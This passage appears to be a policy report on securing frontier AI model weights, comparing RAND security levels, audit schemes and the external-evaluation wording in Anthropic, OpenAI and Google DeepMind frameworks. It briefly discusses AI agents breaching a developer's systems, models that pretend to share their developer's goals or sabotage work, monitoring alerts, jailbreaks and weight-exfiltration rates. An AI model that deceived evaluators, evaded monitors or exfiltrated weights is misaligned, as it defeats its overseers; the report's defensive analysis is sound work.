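| SOC 2 | An accounting firm found that the company's controls met general security criteria, either on one date or over several months | Whether the examined systems include those that hold the weights |
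| ISO 27001 | A certification body found that the company has a working process for identifying and managing security risks | Which attackers the company planned for, and whether its defences would stop them |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Nothing by itself, because it is a catalogue of controls from the US standards agency NIST, which other schemes use for their audits | Defences specific to weights, unless someone adds them |

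Under both SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the company has considerable control over which systems the auditor examines. A developer could get a clean report on its customer product while leaving out the research cluster, even if both hold copies of the same weights. Readers should check the scope of such a report before relying on it. The auditor also judges the company against risks the company has largely identified itself, so a company that never planned for attacks by a hostile state may pass without any defence against them.

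RAND treats several government standards as minimums and adds many other measures at each level. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 includes FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified government data. SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive secrets. A company with a FedRAMP High authorisation has met only one requirement of SL4 and may still, for example, allow too many people to copy the weights.

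Ordinary standards also fit AI data centres poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* explains that monitoring tools designed for office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI cluster. Containing an intrusion can be expensive because the company loses computing time. Standards for unclassified facilities rarely deal properly with emanations, stray signals from equipment that a spy could pick up. The foundation recommends starting from a proven baseline, such as NIST's, and adding an overlay, a set of extra requirements for a particular use.

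NIST is writing its own overlays for AI. In a January outline, NIST (2026) assumed that organisations had already implemented its moderate baseline, which is well below what SL4 requires. The overlays are optional. A developer could promise to follow them, but it would need to specify which overlay and version it meant.

### From a level to a list of requirements

RAND says its lists of defences are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Some of the experts it interviewed wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. An auditor needs more definite criteria to decide whether a company has reached SL3.

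The programme for NIST's July workshop included RAND's ongoing work on an SL3 standard, a CAISI framework for an AI data centre standard, and a talk on AI705, which adapts the US rules for secure government facilities to AI data centres (NIST, 2026). Of these, a finished SL3 standard would probably be the most useful for commitments made today, because developers appear to be closer to SL3 than to SL4 or SL5.

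Thiergart and colleagues have published the most detailed requirements so far, but only for the parts of SL5 that take years to prepare. In their design, the developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights stay in "weight enclaves" on that network, each inside a single building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. Researchers cannot write code interactively in the enclaves, but they can run less thoroughly checked experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, without direct access to the weights.

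Many of these requirements are easy to check:

- On every network link between buildings, the company uses at least two encryption devices from different suppliers.
- At least two authorised people are present whenever anyone is in a secure zone.
- Guards respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where staff leave sensitive material out, or within 15 minutes where they lock it in approved containers.
- Nobody brings wireless devices, cameras or microphones into a secure zone.

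Other parts of the draft let the company decide which of its models need SL5 protection and how often to test whether data can get out. The company's own chief security officer or site manager accredits the facility, so a company could meet the draft without an outsider inspecting the building. A developer that used this draft in a conditional commitment would need to name the models, set a testing schedule and have someone outside the company accredit the facility.

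The limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let the model's normal output through. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the enclave produces a million tokens (word fragments) a second. At about 4 bytes per token, the limit must be at least 4 megabytes a second. A thief using all of that capacity would need almost six days to steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the flow by sending out only the model's final answers, not its reasoning. If the answers made up a tenth of the text, the company could cut the limit to 0.4 megabytes a second. The same theft would then take 58 days, giving the company much longer to notice it.

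But evaluators and internal monitors often need the reasoning, so they would have to work inside the enclave or lose some of their evidence. The draft also requires an escort for anyone in a secure zone who lacks the company's highest internal clearance, so an embedded evaluator would have to go through the same vetting as senior staff or be escorted at all times. A developer that promises both deep outside access and very strong security should settle this conflict in advance.

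Published estimates mostly concern time rather than money. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Preparation has to start before that decision, because chipmakers need years to add security features and secure buildings take a long time to construct. Even Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for some protections that the draft calls for the AI chip itself to control.

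The timetable may already be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues list a company approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Anthropic has already declared that it has met its own threshold for automated research, while SL5 is still at least a year away even on the task force's schedule. A developer could respond by promising to prepare for SL5, such as by building a secure site by a certain date. Outsiders could check that promise long before anyone could certify SL5.

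### Checking a level from outside

Document review is the cheapest check. An auditor reads the security plan, the list of people with access, the supplier contracts and the records of past incidents. This can reveal missing defences but not whether staff follow the plan. The auditor should also ask for a list of every copy of the weights, because an attacker could steal a forgotten copy from a weaker server, however well the others are protected.

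The next check is to compare the plan with the actual systems, for instance by confirming that former employees' accounts no longer work. Some of this could eventually happen remotely. The SL5 draft requires AI chips that can produce a cryptographically signed record of their identity and the software they started with. An outsider could then verify how a chip is set up without trusting the computer around it. But the record covers only the chips the company includes, so someone still has to look for other copies of the model.

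In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break in with the company's permission. Such tests are much smaller than the attacks they imitate. Four people working for two weeks contribute about two person-months, while RAND's SL3 attacker has ten people for perhaps four months, or 40 person-months. An SL5 attacker might spend thousands of person-years. If the testers start without inside knowledge or access, their failure to break in is therefore weak evidence that a system meets the higher levels. RAND recommends giving an elite external team access to the system's design and code, which makes up for some of the missing time. The testers can also start with an ordinary employee's account, so that they spend their time on the defences closest to the weights.

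SL4 goes further and requires the company to try to remove weights from its own systems, both automatically and by hand. It could do this safely with a dummy file of the same size. A single pass or fail would hide much of the useful detail, which is how far the file got, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether that person had the authority to stop it.

Insider-threat exercises need a cooperative employee and a supervisor who knows about the exercise. The employee might ask for access that the job doesn't require, or try to get a sensitive request approved by only one person. If colleagues agree because they know and trust the employee, the written rules provide little protection. At SL4, RAND adds occasional integrity testing of staff. Such tests can damage morale, so staff should at least know the company runs them.

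The auditor must also be able to judge the security level being tested. For SL4, RAND wants testers with experience of intelligence agencies, which few commercial auditors have. METR and other evaluators of AI behaviour may detect sabotage by a model very well but be unqualified to inspect a building for emanations. A full public report could help attackers, so a company could instead publish the auditor's name, the scope, the date, the level tested and the number of serious problems still open, and show the details to its board and the relevant government agencies.

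### Why a certificate dates quickly

RAND counted almost 30,000 critical software flaws reported over a decade. At that rate, roughly 3,000 more appear between two yearly audits. Most will not affect a given developer, but one that does may be enough to expose its model weights. Companies also open data centres, hire staff and change suppliers between audits, which can create routes to the weights that the auditor never saw.

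A company can fall to a lower security level without changing anything. RAND defines each level by an attacker with a given number of people and budget, and models that are good at hacking, such as GPT-6 Astra, let the same people do more. A skilled professional with $10,000 may now be able to do what took a whole team in 2024. A certificate that lists the company's defences would still be accurate, but it would no longer show that they could stop the attacker RAND chose them for.

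A certificate should therefore expire after a fixed time, and sooner if something important changes. A commitment could require a new check after a serious intrusion, the opening of a new site that holds weights, or a large jump in the hacking ability of available models. The developer also needs to check that the certified level is high enough for its newest model. SL3 may be enough for one model and far too weak for its successor, even if the auditor tested the defences a week earlier.

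### Two incidents in October 2026

Two incidents at frontier developers are useful tests of what a security standard should cover, even though no weights were stolen and, as far as the companies know, none were exposed.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers an intrusion by Cathedral, a security startup, which said its AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research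 standards.

According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day. If so, detection worked better than prevention. Both matter, because detection may stop a thief who needs days to move terabytes of weights but may come too late to stop one who needs only minutes to copy a sensitive message.

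The intrusion doesn't settle which RAND level Anthropic has reached. The agents did not get the weights, but this is strong evidence of good security only if they made a serious attempt. The incident does show why an audit should include suppliers, since one limited to the servers that hold the weights would have missed this route into the company. RAND calls for a review of suppliers' security at SL2, and at SL3 it wants their security to match the company's own.

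A developer has good reason to forbid outsiders from reading its staff's salaries, but if it forbids every realistic test, the public learns only about the weaknesses the developer chooses to look for. A standard could require the developer to authorise realistic tests in advance, with agreed limits on what the testers may open and a deadline for reporting it.

In the other incident, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the prosecutors' account. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company determined that the recorder had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors allege that security cameras showed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority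 to enter it. They also allege that on October 5 he left a bag containing a similar device in another room.

Officials alleged that the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

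A standard for model weights alone would hardly protect conversations about training methods. At SL3, RAND calls for routine searches for unauthorised devices where the weights are, which is unlikely to include an executive conference room where people may discuss those methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include eavesdropping among the threats to training secrets. At the fourth of their five levels, they ban outside devices from secure research areas and add soundproof rooms. Executives may hold equally sensitive conversations outside those areas, so a company should choose which rooms to protect based on what people discuss in them.

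Prosecutors also allege that the engineer used an internal productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. Many employees have innocent reasons to do this, so a single search would be a poor warning sign. But a good insider-threat programme might detect an unusual series of searches followed by visits to a restricted room. An auditor could run an exercise to test whether a developer's programme does so, without waiting for a verdict in the case.

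### Slower research and government help

The main objection to strong standards is that security good enough to stop a state would make research much slower. RAND partly agrees. It expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the levels below, and in 2024 it considered SL5 unachievable. The SL5 draft could also make it impractical to train one model across several distant sites, because the company would have to move large amounts of data between weight enclaves on encrypted physical media.

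Protecting training secrets would restrict people even more. The highest security level described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive research areas, although researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. A company that adopted all of these measures might lose many of its best researchers to competitors.

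Developers don't have to protect everything at the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its training secrets at the second. Most researchers could then work much as they do now if they used the weights through restricted software. The company would accept a greater risk that a rival learned its methods, but someone who stole only the methods would still need chips, data and time to build a dangerous model.

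A purpose-built data centre could also reduce the burden of security. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, concluded that adding controls to general-purpose systems has limited benefit. They designed a centre more like a factory, with fixed software, no networking and very few people on site, and found that it could balance security with users' needs. A design exercise can't prove that researchers would tolerate such a centre, but it does suggest that the experience of adding restrictions to an ordinary office may be a poor guide to the burden.

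Security experts disagree about how much security is necessary. Some told RAND that the SL3 defences would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, a company could spend heavily on SL5 and still lose the weights. But SL5 would make the theft much more expensive, and a state can mount only a few operations on that scale.

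Some defences are hard for any company to provide alone. A private employer cannot search intelligence records to find out whether a foreign service has recruited a job applicant, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Government agencies and their contractors also have access to stronger certified encryption equipment than other companies do. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to improve hardware, software, personnel and facility security, so that the United States could protect its AI systems at SL5 if that became strategically important.

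Government help has drawbacks. US security clearances normally require citizenship, which would exclude many AI researchers, and an agency that vets a company's staff and inspects its buildings gains a lot of influence over the company. Government protection can also fail. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

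The case for government help is therefore strong at SL5 and fairly strong for parts of SL4, but developers have little excuse for falling short of SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably reach SL3 for training secrets within recognisable corporate structures, and defence contractors already work under similar rules. A developer could reasonably make an SL5 promise depend on government support, as long as it also explained what it would do with a dangerous model if the support never came, since otherwise it would be promising only to ask for help.

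### When the weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, securing its own copy no longer stops anyone from getting them. RAND excludes such models from its security levels for this reason. A company cannot publish a model and also promise to protect its weights at SL3, so for a developer that normally publishes, a security threshold amounts to a promise to keep some models private. Such a developer has to test a model for dangerous capabilities before publication, because it can't recall the copies afterwards.

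Security still matters until the weights are published. If someone steals them during testing, the developer loses the chance to decide against publication or to remove a dangerous ability first. The developer may also have more capable models that it never intends to publish, and those need the same protection as any other company's models. Training secrets need some protection too, although outsiders can work out some of a developer's methods from its published weights.

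After publication, the developer's main security task is to protect the model's integrity. It can sign the files cryptographically so that users can tell whether someone has altered their copy. It can also protect the training data and the publishing account against tampering, since a valid signature does not rule out a backdoor that an attacker added before the files were signed. These measures do not stop people from misusing a genuine copy or removing its safeguards.

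## How developers' own frameworks word the requirements

A developer is bound by an outside test or a security level only if it has promised to meet it, usually in its frontier safety framework. How binding the promise is depends on its wording. A company that writes "we will test" breaks its promise if it doesn't test, but one that writes "we aim to test" has promised only to try. A company that writes "we may test" has promised nothing, and "we will test if we think it necessary" is hardly stronger, because the company decides whether testing is necessary.

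Anthropic's main document on severe risks is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026), and Google DeepMind's is its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Version 3.1, April 17, 2026). OpenAI has two documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (Version 2, April 15, 2025) includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach when it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28. Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks, and the companies borrow from one another. For example, OpenAI says Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for which dangers to track.

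| Framework | Outside evaluation | Security level named | Due before release? | Wording on outsiders | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Review of a Risk Report, compulsory in two cases | Its own ASL-3 protections. RAND's SL4 appears only as a recommendation to the industry | Review: no. ASL-3 protections: yes | "Will" for compulsory reviews, "work toward" for a general practice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
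| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Third-party tests of capabilities and safeguards | A "High standard" with a list of practices, but no RAND level | Outside tests: no. Security controls: yes, during development | "Will", if OpenAI deems a test warranted and one is available | Chief executive or a delegate. The board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Input from experts, which may include evaluators | ISO 27001 and SOC 2, but no RAND level | Outside input: no. Security programme: runs continuously | "May solicit and obtain" | As above. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees risk for EU purposes |
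| Google DeepMind, Version 3.1 | Consultation with experts | Levels from RAND's scale, as recommendations | Consultation: no fixed deadline. Safeguards against misuse: yes | "As needed" | "The appropriate governance function" |

None of these four documents requires an outside evaluation to be finished before release, though the companies often arrange outside tests beforehand.

### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

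For each capability threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" in another. It expects to carry out the plans whatever its competitors do. It promises to campaign for the recommendations, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, a set of safeguards it already uses. They include filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content. Anthropic also controls who is exempt from the filters, tests its safeguards by attacking them, pays outsiders who find flaws, and has "a number of noteworthy security controls" that this clause does not list. It can change the details as long as the protection stays at least as strong.

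Anthropic's ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. RAND's SL3 includes insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards) than through theft. It also thought that few employees could steal a model. This argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers but weaker for a model that a foreign government badly wants.

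The gap between Anthropic's plan and its recommendation to the industry is wider for novel weapons. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. It will also identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on how to detect them. It recommends that the industry go much further and make even well-funded attackers unlikely to succeed, which would probably mean security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". SL4 is meant to withstand most operations by leading states, and frontier developers have probably not reached it.

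Anthropic writes that it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known weapons and misaligned systems, but can't guarantee it. It makes no such statement about novel weapons. For automated research, where it also recommends roughly SL4, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. A company can lead the industry and still be far below SL4 if its competitors are worse.

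Anthropic's plans for automated research are ambitious in other ways. They include:

- completing "moonshot" research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keeping logs of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff
- testing its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal activity
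- making its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than everyone in its bug-bounty programmes combined

Completing a research project may make SL4 easier to reach, but it isn't the same as reaching it. The industry recommendation also calls for restrictions on employees and contractors that even the chief executive would find hard to bypass, and Anthropic does not promise those either.

Some of the plans come from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says explicitly that they are not hard commitments. The company promises to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal just because it can't meet it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed ones. Outsiders can follow this kind of progress, but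 if Anthropic misses a goal, its main duty is to report the miss.

Separating plans from recommendations helps readers see the gap between them. A company that published only a standard it already met would never have to admit to such a gap. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models pose much of the same risk.

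Little in version 3.4 would stop Anthropic from releasing a model, apart from an appendix on competitors. Anthropic would break its stated plan if it dropped the ASL-3 protections. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It describes its current safeguards in each Risk Report and must then keep to that description or report noteworthy changes. It also promises "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

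### When Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed

Anthropic's general promise on outside review is soft: it will "work toward a practice of seeking comprehensive, public external review". Anthropic calls this an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such work. Review becomes compulsory in only two cases:

- A Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated-research threshold, and the public version is significantly redacted.
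- The Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

Both parts of the first condition must hold, so a report on a model past the threshold doesn't need a review if the public version leaves out little, presumably because any researcher could then assess it. In the summary of its plans, Anthropic misleadingly promises external review of Risk Reports for automated research without mentioning redactions, but it explains in a footnote that the summary adds nothing to the commitments elsewhere in the policy.

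In version 3.2 of its framework, on April 29, 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to ask for a review. This power doesn't depend on any threshold, so the Trust could use it when Anthropic is unsure whether a model has crossed one. The review can be limited to part of a report, and it can be private, so the public might never learn its result.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, after consulting its board, and needs the Trust's approval for its choice. Anthropic sets three criteria:

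- **Expertise.** Reviewers need significant experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. They should know how such tests can mislead, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's goals.
- **Candour.** They should have reasons, such as their reputation, to give an honest opinion. A team whose revenue and success depend entirely on continued work for Anthropic and similar companies should not be chosen.
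- **No conflicts of interest.** The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The same applies to the people doing the review and their superiors, who also may not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at Anthropic.

These rules are fairly strict about financial ties but allow most friendships. METR has disclosed "strong social ties" between its staff and AI companies, but these would rule out a reviewer only if they were as close as family, a romantic relationship or a shared home. A large consulting firm such as Accenture would easily meet the requirement not to depend entirely on AI developers. It is less clear whether its joint investments with Anthropic count as a financial interest, and the Trust's approval would matter most in a case like that.

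The review deadlines do not depend on when a model is released. Reviewers must get the report within a week of the board receiving it, and are then asked to comment within 30 days. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on January 31 that describes its models as of January 1, and releases a model past the automated-research threshold on January 2. The next report may not appear until July 31. If the board and the Trust receive it that day, the reviewers must have it by August 7, and Anthropic will ask for their comments by September 6, eight months after the model went on sale.

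Anthropic may have to publish an analysis when it releases a model, but no outsider has to review that analysis. Anthropic says it will "try to work toward" having outside reviewers finish before the board and the Trust consider a Risk Report, and that it may later require this. Even then, the review would not have to come before a release, because Risk Reports follow their own schedule.

The rules on redactions are much stronger. Anthropic can redact the public version to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and this list isn't exhaustive. It can redact the reviewers' version only for legal reasons, such as keeping its right to treat information as confidential, and it expects to do so rarely.

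Reviewers then assess whether the cuts to the public version are justified and whether any of the cuts bear on the reviewers' disagreements with Anthropic. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Otherwise they can publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Since July, Anthropic has made clear that it can divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes it easier to find the right experts, but it could mean that no outsider reads the whole argument. The review procedure does not require Anthropic to answer the reviewers or to change anything in response to their findings.

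### What OpenAI's two frameworks block

In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI's staff first test the model and send a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report is also required. This report covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose stronger ones.

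But the group can only recommend. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The promise not to deploy until the risk is small enough therefore depends heavily on one person's view of what is small enough. An outsider would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken the promise without a document showing that the company itself thought the risk too high.

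For each of the three dangers OpenAI tracks, its framework requires it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. No other clause in these four documents is both as demanding and as clear. But OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt, and no outsider has to approve it.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It had not done so by August 2026, when it found it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a rewrite was under way and that most of the framework dated to 2023. Version 2 contains no Critical standard, so readers have to infer one from what OpenAI published about Astra. For example, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*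 (2026), the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking because of the model's rating.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for outside involvement in three clauses, and OpenAI judges whether the conditions in each are met. If it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing of dangerous capabilities, it "will work with third-parties" on an independent evaluation "when available and feasible". It makes a similar promise to have third parties test its safeguards by attacking them, if it deems this warranted and high-quality testing is available, and adds that it may seek such testing especially for models above the High threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and the reasons for its decision, so readers should at least be able to see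 whether a third party took part.

OpenAI is firmer about outside checks of security. For High models it "will require" a list of practices, including layered defences, strictly limited access, approval of critical changes by several people, round-the-clock monitoring and regular validation by third-party auditors. The audits don't depend on whether OpenAI thinks they are warranted. But the list is in an appendix of safeguards that OpenAI describes as illustrative, and OpenAI doesn't specify what kind of attacker the defences must withstand. Neither do the general standards it refers to, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001.

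The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy it without further measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The wording on outside evaluation is weaker than in the voluntary document. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and this may include independent evaluators or attacks on the safeguards of models near a new risk tier. The company wrote this framework to meet legal requirements, which may explain the caution, since a firm promise there could have legal consequences as well as bring bad publicity.

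OpenAI has made firmer promises outside its frameworks. On August 7, it announced unconditionally that it "will work with relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test Astra. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four pilot assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. They are to evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't require any of this, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy doesn't mention the METR team that now works inside Anthropic, so either developer could end its programme without changing its framework.

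### Google DeepMind's wording

Google DeepMind's clearest requirement concerns misuse. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company must have safeguards on its use and find the remaining risk acceptable before release. OpenAI's rule for High models is similar, but Google DeepMind makes exceptions for low-risk releases and some later versions.

Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which could be a committee or a senior executive. If the company released a model that turned out to be dangerous, someone reading only this clause would not know who had accepted the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI name the positions of the people responsible.

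Google DeepMind's framework provides for consulting outside experts "as needed", which is a weaker commitment than OpenAI's "will", even with all of OpenAI's conditions. OpenAI would break its promise if it decided that a model warranted outside testing, had a suitable tester available and still didn't use one. It is hard to think of similar evidence that Google DeepMind had consulted too few experts, since the company decides how many it needs.

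Google DeepMind does better on security in one respect. It has used RAND's levels, which specify an attacker, so an auditor who knows the recommended level knows roughly what kind of attack to plan for. But because the level is only recommended, Google DeepMind could fall short of it without breaking a promise.

### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a developer wants to release a model in a month. The model can substantially help someone with an undergraduate biology degree make and spread a known pathogen, but it is not unusually good at automating AI research.

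The model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, so the company's plan calls for ASL-3 protections, which its existing filters and security controls may already provide. The Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve the release, and Anthropic also has to publish an analysis if it judges the model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. Because the model hasn't crossed the automated-research threshold, including it in a Risk Report doesn't make outside review compulsory, however much of the report Anthropic redacts. The Trust could still ask for a review, but the company wouldn't have to wait for it.

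Under OpenAI's framework, the model would probably count as having High capability in biology because it helps novices create a known threat. OpenAI would therefore need High security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. It might be able to reuse safeguards from an earlier model, but the Safety Advisory Group would still have to assess whether they are sufficient for this one before the chief executive decides. OpenAI would bring in outside testers if it judged this warranted and could find suitable ones.

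Google DeepMind first assesses how much expected harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. If the model reaches a Critical Capability Level, the company must put safeguards against misuse in place and judge the remaining risk acceptable before release. It consults outside experts if it thinks it needs them.

All three companies would therefore have to protect the model against misuse, but none would have to let an outsider test it. They differ mainly in the paperwork and in who signs off.

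A good evaluation can force a decision under all three frameworks, even though none of them requires it. An evaluator invited by the developer might, for example, find a reliable way past the filters a week before release. OpenAI promises to check reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working and to review whether they are still sufficient. Since High models need sufficient safeguards before deployment, an honest review would probably delay the release. Anthropic would have to decide whether its filters were still at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. If the same method had also worked on those, Anthropic could argue that it was still keeping to its plan. Google DeepMind would have to reconsider whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

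The frameworks differ much more if the model turns out to be better at biology than expected. Suppose it can replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team developing a new weapon as dangerous as COVID-19. The model would then cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons and very probably OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology.

OpenAI would then have to stop developing the model until it had specified Critical safeguards and security controls for biology. Anthropic could proceed once it had extended protections of ASL-3 strength to the most likely routes to such a weapon. It would recommend something like SL4 to the industry but would not have to reach that level itself. Google DeepMind has no separate level for novel weapons, so its requirements would stay the same, although the remaining risk would be harder to accept. OpenAI's written requirement is the strictest of the three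 in this case, but its effect would depend on a standard that OpenAI writes itself.

### Is flexible wording justified?

Developers have good reasons to avoid very specific promises. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer: its tests should give warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold scale-up away. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It replaced the number with a general requirement for informal estimates. If it had kept the number, its staff might have had to report results more precisely than they thought was justified.

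Lists of safeguards can also become outdated. A developer that promised a particular filter might have to keep using it after attackers learned to beat it. Anthropic now considers specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. For known weapons, the developer should be able to make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It could meet that standard with filters, restricted access or a method nobody has invented yet.

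Flexible wording about outside tests has a more practical justification, because a developer can't promise the time of an organisation it doesn't control. AISI, for instance, had not resumed most of its evaluation work when OpenAI released Astra. If OpenAI had promised not to release a model with Critical hacking ability until AISI had fully tested it, OpenAI might have had to hold back Astra for weeks because of problems at AISI. Companies are unlikely to make a promise that lets one evaluator's staffing or security problems stop their releases, though some people would welcome such a delay.

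The objection to many of these clauses is that they cannot be enforced. One way to test this is to ask what evidence would show that the company had broken the clause. For Anthropic's 30-day review, an outsider could in principle establish that the company never asked anyone to comment. OpenAI promises to use third parties when it deems deeper testing warranted, so showing a breach would require evidence of what the company had privately concluded. No evidence could show a breach of a clause that says only that the company "may" do something.

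*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the 2025 text for saying little about how much assurance safeguards must provide. "Sufficiently minimize" could mean that OpenAI is 60 percent sure the safeguards will hold or 99.9 percent sure. Anthropic's phrase "strong argument" has the same weakness. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's policy, approves releases under it and proposes changes to it.

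Developers have a much stronger case for flexibility in choosing tests and filters, which need to change as models improve, than in deciding whether any outsider will test a dangerous model at all. A developer could promise an outside evaluation and leave the methods open. Because evaluators are scarce, it has reason to plan for having none available, but it can do that without a clause that lets it skip the evaluation without telling anyone.

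Developers can write precise rules when they want to. In August OpenAI said that when its monitors raise a highest-priority alert about a model in training or testing, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule specifies who must act, by when, and what happens if they remain unsure. It doesn't depend on any particular monitoring technique, so OpenAI can improve the monitors without changing the rule.

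A developer could word a promise about outside evaluation in the same way. It could commit to giving an independent evaluator at least 20 business days with the final version of any model above a biological-weapons threshold, including a copy without safeguards. If no qualified evaluator was available, it would delay the release or publish its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic already accepts a similar rule for its safeguards, under which it must keep to what it described in its last Risk Report or disclose noteworthy changes. Some companies would probably give a standard excuse, such as that no suitable evaluator was free, but evaluators could then say publicly whether anyone had asked them.

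## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

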